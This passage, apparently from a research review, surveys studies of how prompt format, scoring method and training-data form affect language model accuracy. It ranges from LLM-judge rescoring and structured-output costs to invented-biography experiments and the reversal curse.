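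GPT-4o had the widest gap on MMLU, from 33% with a question mark to 79% with an "@" sign. Most of that gap comes from three of the 30 characters, since the other 27 gave scores between 65% and 79%. The scoring method may also have widened it. Su and colleagues scored the other models by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers, but OpenAI's interface did not provide these, so they used a search pattern to extract GPT-4o's choice from its written response. After the standard pattern failed, they wrote another, and they do not report how many answers the new one missed.

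When Su and colleagues used an extra sentence in the prompt to name the separator, Llama-3.1-70B's average on a test of common sense rose from 52% to 78%, and the gap between the best and worst separators fell from 40 points to 18.

### How much of the effect comes from scoring

Researchers need an automatic way to mark thousands of answers. One method, matching, accepts an answer only if it contains the expected text in the expected place. Another, the probability method, doesn't let the model write anything and counts whichever possible answer the model gives the highest probability as its choice. When Sclar and her colleagues changed a single detail of a format in 2023, accuracy moved by at least five points 24% of the time under matching, but only 11% under the probability method.

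Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked whether better marking would remove the effect altogether. They tested seven models:

- four with public weights: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B
- three commercial ones: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond (very hard science questions). The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH, and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

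For each benchmark they used 12 prompt templates, which differed in the wording of the instructions, the option labels and the form of answer requested. They scored the answers by conventional methods where these existed, and then again with a language model as judge. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched the correct answer.

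Under conventional scoring, Gemma-2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a percentage point. The ranking of the models also became more stable. For the four public models on ARC-Challenge, the average correlation between the rankings under two templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order.

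For multiple-choice questions, the conventional method compared the probabilities of the options, while the judge marked a response that the model had written freely, so the two methods differed in more than how generously they marked. A model that is about to write "The answer is B" may give very little probability to a bare "B" as its first word, and the comparison then depends on small differences between unlikely options. On NarrativeQA, the conventional score counted shared words, so "Fifty years" got half marks when the correct answer was "50 years". On MATH, where the conventional method could recognise equivalent expressions, both methods gave stable results.

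The judge also improved results for older models, reducing Llama-2-7B-Chat's standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02 and raising its average from 37% to 56%. Scoring methods therefore probably inflated some of the early findings. They may not explain the 76-point spread, though, because Sclar and her colleagues used different tasks and mostly models without post-training.

Language models are not always reliable judges. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that rewording the judge's instructions changed the preferred response in 5 of 20 cases. But those judges had to choose the better of two responses, which is more a matter of taste than matching an answer to a known correct one. Hua and colleagues also got nearly the same results on ARC-Challenge with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and three students who marked a sample by hand agreed closely with Gemini.

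### What averages hide

The students' marks are also the best evidence that some sensitivity to prompt format is real. The students marked one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with every question asked under all 12 templates. Hua and colleagues then counted the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time.

| Benchmark | Model | Same verdict under all 12 templates |
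|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |
| All six | | 73% |

For just over a quarter of the questions, at least one template changed whether the answer was correct. On GPQA Diamond, this happened for nearly half. Random sampling cannot be the cause because the models always chose the most probable next token. Marking errors can explain little of the change on GPQA Diamond, where the students rarely disagreed. The figure for MATH is harder to interpret because the templates also contained different worked examples.

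Hua and colleagues nevertheless concluded that templates have minimal impact on whether answers are correct. Their conclusion is more reasonable than it may look, because agreement across 12 templates is a strict test that a single odd result can spoil. They also report Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement defined as

κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

Here P is the share of pairs of templates that gave the same verdict on a question, and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. With only two possible verdicts, Pₑ is at least one half, so two templates can disagree on at most (1 − κ)/2 of the questions. Kappa was 0.81 overall and 0.67 on GPQA Diamond, so switching templates changed the verdict on fewer than 10% of questions overall and fewer than 17% on GPQA Diamond.

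Average accuracy can stay the same even with changes of that size. Suppose a model answers ten questions under two templates, missing questions 1 and 2 under the first and questions 3 and 4 under the second. It scores 80% both times, but four of the ten answers have changed between right and wrong. In general, if accuracy is a under both templates, the share of answers that change in this way can be anything from zero to twice the smaller of a and 1 − a.

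Gemma-2 was similar on ARC-Challenge. Its average accuracy was about 90% under every template, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point, but whether its answer was marked correct changed with the template on 7 of the 50 questions in the students' sample. Someone choosing between models can reasonably ignore these changes, but they matter more to someone who wants to know whether a model can reliably produce a particular fact.

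Frederic Sadrieh's master's thesis at the University of Potsdam offers a way to separate the two kinds of sensitivity. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, defines a local span and a global span. Let s(j, t) be the score on question j under template t. Then

local span = the average over questions of [max s(j, t) − min s(j, t)],

global span = the best template's average score − the worst template's average score,

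interaction fraction = 1 − global span / local span.

If one template is best and another is worst on every question, the two spans are equal and the fraction is 0. In the ten-question example, the global span is 0 and the local span is 0.4, so the fraction is 1.

Sadrieh fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with between 0.6 and 8 billion weights, then tested them on 11 datasets they had not trained on, using templates written by people. The interaction fraction averaged 54%, so more than half of the variation on individual questions came from the pairing of a template with a question rather than from some templates being better than others. The fraction was 66% for the smallest Qwen model and 41% for the largest. It also differed greatly between datasets. On HellaSwag, where models choose the most plausible ending for a passage, it was 15%, because a few templates were bad for nearly every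 question.

"Interaction" here has its statistical meaning, that the effect of the template depends on the question. This differs from the interaction problem of knowledge engineering, so the 54% does not measure how much of that problem remains. The fraction compares ranges, so it isn't a share of variance in the usual sense. A model that changed its answers erratically would have a fraction close to 1, because its errors would fall on different questions under each template and mostly cancel out in the averages.

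*Flaw or Artifact?* and Sadrieh's thesis reach opposite conclusions about scoring by comparing probabilities, which suggests that no scoring method is neutral for every model. Hua and colleagues found that comparing probabilities exaggerated sensitivity. Sadrieh, who mainly scored written answers by their overlap with the correct text, found that it made the gap between the best and worst templates smaller. He argues that it conceals sensitivity because the model only has to rank a given list of possible answers. The results probably differ because Sadrieh had trained his models to give short answers in the expected form, while Hua and colleagues used chat models that often answer in sentences.

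A model can become more consistent without becoming more accurate. One of Sadrieh's training methods roughly halved the variation on individual questions in the two smaller models. He examined six questions on which an ordinarily trained model had been especially inconsistent. A model trained with the new method gave the same answer across all templates on four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

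### Answers that a program cannot read

A model may also give a good answer in a form that the marking program cannot interpret. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often this happens by putting the same questions into five wrappers, which are sets of instructions about the form of the answer. The plain wrapper asked only for the answer. Another asked for JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. Two more asked for labelled lines, one of them with markers around the answer, and the last asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The study tested four models on seven tasks, with 200 questions per task and five runs of each prompt, for a total of 140,000 responses.

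The Format Sensitivity Index is the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst wrappers on a task. Mehta calculated the same gap for the share of answers that the marking program could read. Averaged over the seven tasks, in percentage points, the gaps were:

| Model | Gap in accuracy | Gap in readable answers |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55 | 74 |
| Mistral-7B | 22 | 28 |
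| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2 | 0.3 |

For example, the JSON wrapper included an instruction not to use markdown, a simple notation for formatting text, but 85% of Phi-4's responses began with a markdown code fence, a row of characters that marks a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the responses and counted the rest as wrong. Phi-4's accuracy was therefore 0.7%, which is almost no evidence of whether it could answer the questions.

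Across all combinations of model, task and wrapper, accuracy had a correlation of 0.83 with the share of readable answers. Some of that correlation is automatic, because accuracy can never exceed that share. The study also cut off every response after 24 tokens, so a model that reasoned at any length under the wrapper that asked for reasoning first would have been cut off before it answered.

Mehta also reports that, over five runs of the same prompt, the model gave more than one answer in 42% of cases. These runs included some random sampling, unlike those of Hua and colleagues, so the two sets of figures are not comparable. But because answers can change even when the prompt stays the same, a changed answer is not necessarily an effect of format.

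An unreadable answer is a scoring error in a test of what a model knows, but a real failure in software. The knowledge engineers at the 2023 hackathon found that one syntax error could stop a script. Developers can often prevent such failures with tools that force a model's output to follow a given structure, but Mehta did not test these tools.

Asking for structured output can also change the answer. *The Format Tax* (2026) reports that every model with public weights in its tests did worse on reasoning problems when it had to produce structured output, and that the request in the prompt was enough to cause this, probably because the model shortened or redirected its written reasoning to fit the format. Thinking almost removed the loss, since the model could work out the answer before formatting it. Three small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, had little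 or no loss.

### The strongest models of 2026

Most of the models above are small or old, and recent tests suggest that more capable ones are less sensitive. *CombEval* (2026) gave models counting problems in two logically equivalent wordings and checked how often they solved both. Because this measure compares answers question by question, gains on some questions cannot offset losses on others. GPT-5.5's score was only 0.76% lower when both answers had to be right than on the original wording alone. The drop was larger for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, although each model's average score was similar on the two wordings. However, a test with two wordings is much more lenient than one with 12.

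*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) also found that the prompt had little effect. Each of eight models did about equally well on 1,037 questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, whether it received no special prompt, the role of an expert or a required format. For GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, accuracy differed by no more than two percentage points between prompts. But the leading models scored between 97% and 99%, and if a model is 98% accurate under two prompts, at most 4% of its answers can differ between them. The statistical test compared overall accuracy, so it would not have detected changes in individual answers that cancelled out.

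Large effects still occur. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested models on legal classification with a standard prompt that included worked examples. GPT-5.4 scored between 36% and 67% on five of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 87% on all five. On one task, GPT-5.4 reached 92.9% with a simpler prompt and no examples, so the standard prompt had hidden its ability to do that task. But removing examples changes a prompt's content as well as its format, so this is not strictly format sensitivity.

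Numerical problems avoid most disputes over wording. *A Benchmark on LLM-Based Power Flow Computation* (2026) asked models to calculate how electricity flows through a grid. The same change in prompt format raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's average error by 73% and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 13%. GPT-3.5 Turbo was badly wrong in at least 90% of cases under every format. The paper suggests that format matters most when a model can do a task but not reliably. This would fit the results on GPQA Diamond.

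No comparable measurement appears to exist for GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4. A good one would use questions hard enough that the model gets about half of them right, with a dozen or more templates and several runs of each. Researchers could then take the share of verdicts that change between templates and subtract the share that change between runs of the same template. The difference would be the effect of format on individual answers, which none of these studies has isolated for any model.

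## What a format-dependent answer shows about knowledge

Suppose a model picks alcoholism from a list of possible risk factors for pneumococcal meningitis but leaves it out when asked an open question about who is at risk. The inheritance view predicts this gap, but the gap has at least three other possible explanations, none of which requires the knowledge to be tied to a context.

### Four explanations

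| Explanation | What went wrong | What should restore the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The model took the request for a different task | Clearer instructions or worked examples |
| Output cost | Producing the required form interfered with finding the answer | Working out the answer first and formatting it later |
| Uncertainty | Two answers were almost equally probable, and the format tipped the balance | Better knowledge of the fact |
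| Context-bound recall | The model has the fact but reaches it only from some contexts | A prompt that resembles one of those contexts |

Uncertainty is easy to mistake for context-bound recall. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 52% and a rival answer 48%. In many experiments the model always outputs the more probable answer, so it will be right every time it gets this prompt. If a new format moves three percentage points from the right answer to the rival, the model will be wrong every time. It looks as if the model can recall the fact in only one format, but it was close to guessing in both. With context-bound recall, the model should give the right answer a high probability in one format and a low probability in another.

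Of these explanations for a format-dependent answer, only context-bound recall directly supports the inheritance view. Misreading supports the relocation view if each task needs its own careful instructions. Difficulty with the output format and uncertainty are both compatible with the removal view, since a model with general knowledge may still format answers badly or know some facts poorly.

### Misread tasks

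Many studies of format sensitivity used prompts that barely stated the task. For example, a prompt might contain a film review without asking for a judgment or listing the allowed labels, and the model would carry on describing the film. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared ten such prompts with ten that gave instructions, on each of three tasks. On MMLU, Llama-3.1-8B averaged 44% with the minimal prompts, with a standard deviation of 14 points across prompts. With instructions it averaged 57%, and the standard deviation fell to 0.6 points. This favours the explanation that the model misread the task over the explanation that it can recall a fact only in contexts like the original one, because one general instruction is unlikely to resemble the original context of thousands of different facts. But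 the same model did worse with instructions on a news classification task.

Pecher and colleagues also trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict the answer from a model's internal state at one layer. Probes on the middle layers did well with both kinds of prompt, while probes near the output did much worse. The researchers concluded that the models could do the tasks internally but failed when producing the output. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because they trained the probes on labelled examples. A probe can learn to detect positive words in a film review even if the model has not identified the task as judging the review.

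A model can also answer consistently when it has misread a task. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) tested models on programming tasks with incomplete descriptions. Their programs were 2.79 times as inconsistent as those for the original tasks. But on 50–73% of the incomplete tasks from one benchmark, all ten attempts produced programs that behaved identically. These attempts all followed the same interpretation, so repeating the prompt would not have revealed that others were possible.

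Some wordings change the task more subtly. In *How Prompts Move Language Model Behavior*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) treat prompts as frames that make one interpretation more prominent. They gave models pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. With a neutral prompt, Mistral-7B recognised 19% of the contradictions. That share rose to 45% when the prompt emphasised conflict and fell to 5% when it emphasised support. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 81%, 97% and 69%.

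The sentences stayed the same and the task required little outside knowledge, so the prompts probably changed the models' standard for calling something a contradiction. The prompts differed in emphasis as well as form, so this isn't strictly format sensitivity. It does suggest a way to recognise misreading, because the errors should lean towards whatever the wording emphasises. The effects were weaker when Kim and colleagues used prompts to change which evidence a model selected or how it organised a question with several steps.

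### The cost of the output form

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) tested how the required output affects accuracy on difficult competition mathematics. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 89% when asked to think step by step, 81% when asked for a detailed analysis in prose, and 53% when asked for the same analysis in JSON, so the length of the instructions explains only a small part of the drop. Much of the rest came from responses cut off by the token limit. However, GPT-4o-mini scored 28 points lower with JSON than with the step-by-step prompt even when its token limit was four times as high.

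In a separate run, Haiku scored 82% when it reasoned freely before converting its work to JSON, and 54% when it did both at once. This is what we would expect if having to produce JSON interferes with reasoning. Fan attributes the drop to a lack of spare capacity, because JSON made no significant difference on easy problems. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 89% with all three prompts, and Haiku had matched that score with the step-by-step prompt. A model's accuracy without JSON therefore doesn't reliably predict how much JSON will lower that accuracy.

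*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) separates asking for JSON from forcing a model to produce it with software that blocks any token that would break the format. Asking barely lowered scores, while forcing lowered them by anywhere from 1 point for Qwen3-8B to 25 points for Llama-3.1-8B. This conflicts with *The Format Tax*, which attributes most of the loss to the request. The difficulty of the problems may explain the disagreement, since *Inference for Reasoning Models* used school-level arithmetic problems, on which Fan also found little loss.

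These tests mostly involved long calculations. The difficulty of writing in a particular format is a less plausible explanation when a model has to recall a single fact, because writing "alcoholism" inside a JSON field takes very little work.

### Irrelevant prompts that help

If context-bound recall were common, a prompt should help by resembling the text in which the model learned a fact. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked for prompts that helped despite having no apparent connection to the task. A language model wrote 24 prompts on topics such as personas, rituals or tone, and a filter rejected any that contained words related to the task. They tested the prompts on sample questions, had the model write variations on the best five, and repeated this for three rounds.

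With the resulting irrelevant prompts, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 60.1% for the best of seven standard prompts and 68.0% for prompts that a program wrote for each benchmark. On medical exam questions, it scored 88% with the irrelevant prompts and 83% with the best standard prompt. OLMo-3-7B also did better with the irrelevant prompts than with standard ones, but the two smallest models did not.

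The prompts contained no medical facts, so the additional correct answers must have come from knowledge or reasoning that the model already had. Other results make context-bound recall an unlikely explanation for the improvement. On the science questions in GPQA, prompts made mostly of gibberish worked about as well as readable ones. Qwen3.5-27B also had the same average score with a single irrelevant prompt for all seven benchmarks as with a separate prompt for each. One text seems unlikely to resemble the contexts in which the model learned facts about medicine and physics as well as methods for solving arithmetic problems.

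Output cost is more likely to be involved, because even the gibberish prompts told the model how to present its answer. But it is probably not the whole explanation, because Batorski and colleagues report that accuracy fell when they removed other parts of the prompts.

Some prompts also transferred poorly between tasks. OLMo-3-7B scored 90% on arithmetic word problems with a prompt found for that benchmark, but only 14% with one found for medical questions. The medical questions were multiple-choice, so the medical prompt may have encouraged a kind of answer that did not suit arithmetic. This gives some support to the relocation view, because someone had to use questions with known answers to search for a prompt that suited the task. The universal prompt is evidence against that view, at least for the largest model.

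### Uncertain answers

Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping from Meaning*, sampled answers to several paraphrases of each question, represented each answer as a set of numbers, and divided the variance:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the averages for different wordings.

If nearly all of the variance is within wordings, the model is uncertain however the question is worded. Cox and colleagues found that sampling answers across paraphrases predicted whether the model was right better than repeating one wording did. This fits the uncertainty explanation, because a single wording can obscure how close the alternatives are. Cox and colleagues interpret variation between wordings as a sign that the model has learned answers to particular strings of words rather than to their meaning, which is closer to context-bound recall. Their measure alone does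 not distinguish these explanations.

Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, add the user's intent to the calculation. They wrote 24 estimation tasks on subjects such as transport and personal finance. For each task they varied what the user wanted to know, for example by changing the income in a question about tax. They also reworded the questions by translating them through several languages and back into English. They then divided the variance in the answers into three shares:

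share due to intent + share due to wording + remaining share = 1.

If a model understands its users, their intent should explain much of the variance in its answers, and their wording should explain little. In the two smaller Llama models, intent explained only about 20% of the variance, and most of the rest was variation between answers to the same prompt, so their instability was mainly uncertainty. In the three larger models, from the Llama and Gemma families, intent explained about 50%, but wording also had more influence than in the smaller models. The tasks asked for estimates with no single correct answer, so Kunievsky and Evans measured consistency, not factual recall.

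Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, changed the wording, format, surrounding text or language of 4,411 factual questions and mathematical problems, and recorded each model's internal state just before it began to answer. Among questions that a model had first answered correctly, it was more likely to stay correct on those where its internal state was more stable. For Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on the changed questions was 84% for the more stable group and 66% for the less stable one. In one case, extra text around a question about the Mexican municipality of Acolman led a model to place Acolman in Pakistan.

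Since the internal states already differed before the model produced any text, at least part of the problem arises before the output begins. But Shi and colleagues cannot tell uncertainty from context-bound recall, because a well-learned fact may have both a stable internal state and a reliable answer. The probability the model assigned to the right answer in each format would help separate the two, since a drop from 95% to 5% would be hard to explain as a near tie between answers.

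### The same questions in four formats

*Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether training on several question formats makes models more consistent. The study began with 80,694 multiple-choice questions from six English and Chinese benchmarks. Language models removed questions that made no sense without their options or had no single answer, then rewrote and checked the rest. This left 11,842 questions, each in multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended form.

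One of the questions gives a country's income, consumption, government spending and investment, and asks for its net exports, which are −50. The multiple-choice version offers four values, the true/false version asks whether net exports are −50, and the open version asks what they are.

Each format had three paraphrases, and a model solved a format if it answered at least two of them correctly. Liu and colleagues define three measures:

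any-format score = share of questions solved in at least one format,

all-format score = share of questions solved in all four formats,

cross-format robustness = all-format score / any-format score.

Suppose a model solves three of ten questions in all four formats, five in only some formats, and two in none. Its any-format score is 80%, its all-format score is 30%, and its robustness is 3/8, or 37.5%.

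They fine-tuned GLM4-9B on 9,476 of the questions and tested it on the other 2,366. The table gives the results as percentages:

| Extra training | Any format | All four | Robustness | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill in the blank | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| All questions in four formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |
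| 30% of questions in four formats | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |

Training on all four formats raised the all-format score from 12.08% to 19.61%, while training on multiple choice alone left it at 12.09%. But the four-format training used about twice as many examples, so the fairest comparison is with the third row. There, Liu and colleagues used the same number of examples as in the multiple-choice training, but rewrote into other formats only the 30% of questions on which the model had been most inconsistent. The score still reached 17.8%, so the variety of formats mattered more than the number of examples.

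The results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Its all-format score rose from 6.7% to 13.4% with four formats, but only to 6.8% with multiple choice. The larger GLM4-32B rose from 26.0% to 31.1%.

### Guessing and unequal difficulty

The robustness figures make the models look less consistent than they are. A model that guesses on a true/false question has an even chance of getting two out of three paraphrases right. With four options, its chance on the multiple-choice version is 3 × 0.25² × 0.75 + 0.25³, or about 16%. Even if it could never solve the other two formats, its any-format score would be about

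1 − (0.5 × 0.84) = 58%.

The untrained GLM4-9B scored 76.7%, so many of the questions it solved in at least one format may have been lucky guesses. Lucky guesses enlarge the denominator of the robustness measure, which makes the measure too low. The formats also require different knowledge. For example, to reject the statement that net exports are 150, a model may only need to detect that 150 is too high.

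The difficulty of individual formats also limits robustness. A model cannot solve more questions in all four formats than it solves in its worst format, which for the untrained GLM4-9B was fill-in-the-blank, at 24.8%. Given the model's any-format score, its robustness could not have exceeded 32%.

A better test uses only the questions that the model solved as fill-in-the-blank, where guessing seldom works. The untrained model solved 49% of these questions in every format (the all-format score divided by the fill-in-the-blank score), compared with 60% after training on all formats and 53% after training on multiple choice. The inconsistency was therefore real, as the model often produced an answer in one format but failed to recognise or produce it in another. Faulty rewriting accounts for some of these failures, because human reviewers judged that about 8% of a sample of rewrites did not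 preserve the intended answer.

Other studies found that neither format is consistently harder. In *LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests understanding of recordings, models passed only the multiple-choice version in 19% of cases and only the open version in 6%. Either guessing or recognising the right option would produce this pattern. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven models six medical cases in both formats, and the format changed the verdict in 16 of 42 comparisons. In ten of those, the model passed only the open version. On one case about the neck, all seven models passed the open version and only one passed the multiple-choice version. Researchers therefore cannot correct for the difference in difficulty by adding a fixed number of points to one format.

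Answer format may affect people less than it affects language models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that nine people had similar average scores on reasoning puzzles whether they chose an answer or generated one, while language models' scores differed much more. Nine people are too few to settle this, and the puzzles did not test recall of facts.

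### What training on more formats changes

GLM4-9B's score on open questions rose from 26.6% to 34.2% after training on all four formats. Guessing cannot explain much of that gain. The test questions were not in the training set, although some overlap is possible because MMLU-Pro, one of the six benchmarks, took some of its questions from MMLU, another of them. Practising on other questions probably taught the model how to interpret each format and what kind of answer to give. So the earlier errors more likely came from misreading the question or difficulty producing the answer than from facts the model could recall only in certain contexts, because practice with different facts should not make those facts available.

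A supporter of the inheritance view can point out that pretraining had not made the model robust and that more multiple-choice practice did not help. Someone had to supply the other formats, much as Bylander and Chandrasekaran's engineer had to write separate rules for diagnosis and prediction. But the engineer had to write both sets of rules for every fault, while Liu and colleagues needed all four formats only for a sample of questions, and the benefit extended to questions outside it. Rewriting a random 10% of the training questions raised the all-format score to 16.2%. If the effort does not grow with the number of facts, most of the extra work caused by the interaction problem disappears, which supports the removal view.

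That support is limited, because the trained model still solved fewer than one question in five in all four formats. The improvement also hardly extended to BIG-Bench Hard, a separate set of reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 23.4% to 24.6% on open questions and by less than one point on multiple-choice and true/false questions.

The experiment also tested the model only on formats it had practised. Researchers could train a model on three of the formats and test it on the fourth. If it improved as much on the fourth as it does with direct practice, it would have learned to use its knowledge regardless of format. If it did not improve, developers would have to provide practice for each new format, as the inheritance view predicts, though not for each new fact. Researchers could test the relocation view by comparing the trained model with one that had not had this training but was given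 a few worked examples in its prompt. If the examples helped as much as training, the missing preparation could go in the prompt.

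## Whether a fact learned in one form can be used in another

Asking a model one question in four formats can show that its answers are inconsistent, but not which forms of the fact were in its training text. Developers seldom publish that text, and nobody could read all of it. Some researchers therefore invent facts and decide how each one appears in training, so that any other form is new to the model.

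### Invented biographies

The most detailed experiments of this kind come from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1. They invented 100,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. A program turned each person's details into a six-sentence biography, choosing each sentence from about 50 templates. One biography begins "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996" and then mentions Princeton, MIT, communications, Meta and Menlo Park.

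The main experiment had three steps:

1. Train a small network from scratch on everyone's biography until it can reproduce the facts almost perfectly.
2. Fine-tune it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?"
3. Ask the same six questions about the other half, and accept only exact answers.

A wrong answer in the third step is probably a failure to retrieve a stored fact. The network has encoded every fact by the end of the first step, and it has been trained on the same questions about 50,000 people, so it is unlikely to misinterpret them.

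With one biography per person, always in the same order, the network answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. More than half of those answers were birth dates, which came straight after the name. A larger network that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. Rewriting the biographies made a great difference:

| Biographies per person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in a fixed order | 9.7% |
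| Five, with new wording but the same order | 41% |
| Five, with the same wording but shuffled sentences | 70% |
| Five, with new wording and shuffled sentences | 96.6% |

To explain this, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes to predict each detail from the network's internal state at different points in a biography. When the network had trained on one biography per person, a probe could predict the employer only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name, where it was nearly always right. The network had linked Meta to everything before it in the text, including the birth date and the university, rather than to Anya alone. When the network had trained on five shuffled rewrites of each biography, the probes could predict all six details as soon as the name appeared.

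With single biographies, recall was therefore entirely context-bound, since the model produced the employer only when prompted with the biography itself. The order of the sentences had become part of how the knowledge was represented, as had the order of the conditions in MYCIN's Rule 535.

Two further results suggest that developers need not rewrite every fact. When Allen-Zhu and Li included questions about half of the people in the first stage of training, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. In another experiment, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each and fine-tuned only on questions about them. Accuracy for the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The network had apparently learned from the celebrities' biographies to attach details to names, and did the same for everyone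 else. But adding general text instead of the celebrities did not have this effect, so the facts that are written in several ways probably have to resemble the others in form.

### Operations on facts that a model can recall

In *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li took a network that had read five varied biographies per person and could recall nearly every birth date and major. They then fine-tuned it on questions that required one more step, such as whether Anya was born in an even-numbered month. For some questions they gave each major an arbitrary rank from 0 to 99. The network either answered directly or first wrote out the relevant fact, such as "October". After training on questions about 50,000 people, the scores on other people were:

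| Question | Guessing | Direct answer | Fact written out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this person's birth month even? | 50.0% | 95.3% | 99.5% |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2% | 85.6% | 99.0% |
| Which of two people has the higher-ranked major? | 50.5% | 53.9% | 99.6% |
| How far apart are two people's majors in rank? | 1.0% | 1.1% | 98.4% |

The 95.3% is less impressive than it looks. The network only had to sort 12 months into odd and even, but with questions about 10,000 people it scored just 76% when answering directly. Practice at writing out the facts barely helped when it later had to answer without writing them out. It could also have trouble giving only the birth year, which always followed the month and day in the biographies, even when it could give the full date.

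Varied rewrites thus let the model recall the facts without relying on the wording of one text, but did not let it use them in every operation. Thinking can help with many of the questions that remain difficult, because the model writes the fact down before using it.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested the other direction, giving the network all of a person's details and asking for the first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even with five shuffled biographies per person and even when the first stage of training included similar questions. It improved only when the training biographies put some of the details before the name.

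### The reversal curse

In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found the same failure in a much larger model that had already been trained on a lot of ordinary text. They invented celebrities with unique descriptions, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". One set of 30 facts always put the name first, and another set of 30 always put the description first. A third set appeared in both orders, so that the model could learn that such statements are reversible. Each fact had 30 paraphrases that kept its order.

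They fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion weights, and tested it with new wordings:

| Order in training | Same order in the test | Opposite order in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When given a description from the first set, GPT-3 assigned the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Paraphrasing helped with the biographies but not here, because every paraphrase kept the name and description in the same order.

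The way training measures error explains much of this. Let A be the name and B the description. Ignoring the words between them, the error on a sentence that puts A first is

−log p(A) − log p(B | A).

Training on this sentence raises p(B | A), the probability of the description after the name. Nothing in the error depends on p(A | B), which the model needs when someone asks who directed the film. A reasoner with one consistent set of beliefs could get from one to the other by Bayes' rule:

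p(A | B) = p(B | A) × p(A) / p(B).

A network computes each probability from whatever its weights associate with the text so far, without applying this rule. Berglund and colleagues suggest that training on "A is B" adds information about B to the network's internal representation of A, but doesn't reward adding information about A to its representation of B.

Theoretical work supports this account for simplified networks. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that, under certain assumptions, training from A to B leaves the weights that would link B back to A at zero. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) describes an earlier proof for a one-layer network, in which the forward probability approaches one while the reverse probability never rises above chance.

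Berglund and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on real people. It named 79% of the parents of 1,000 celebrities, but when given a parent's name, it identified the celebrity only 33% of the time. The second test used only pairs in which GPT-4 had already named the parent, so the contrast is sharper than these figures show. The celebrity test is less conclusive than the experiment with invented facts, because nobody outside OpenAI knew how often each pair appeared in the training text, or in which order.

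### The same facts in the weights and in the prompt

A model that cannot reverse a fact from its training can usually reverse one in its prompt. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, compared the two using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They either fine-tuned the model on a set of invented facts or put the facts in its prompt, then gave it the same test. On questions about the celebrities from *The Reversal Curse*, it was almost always right with the facts in the prompt and almost never right after fine-tuning.

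The model had to choose among four names, so guessing would have scored 25%. It did worse because it tended to choose names it had been trained to produce, whatever the description. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects this bias, and does not measure how weakly the model linked the description to the right name.

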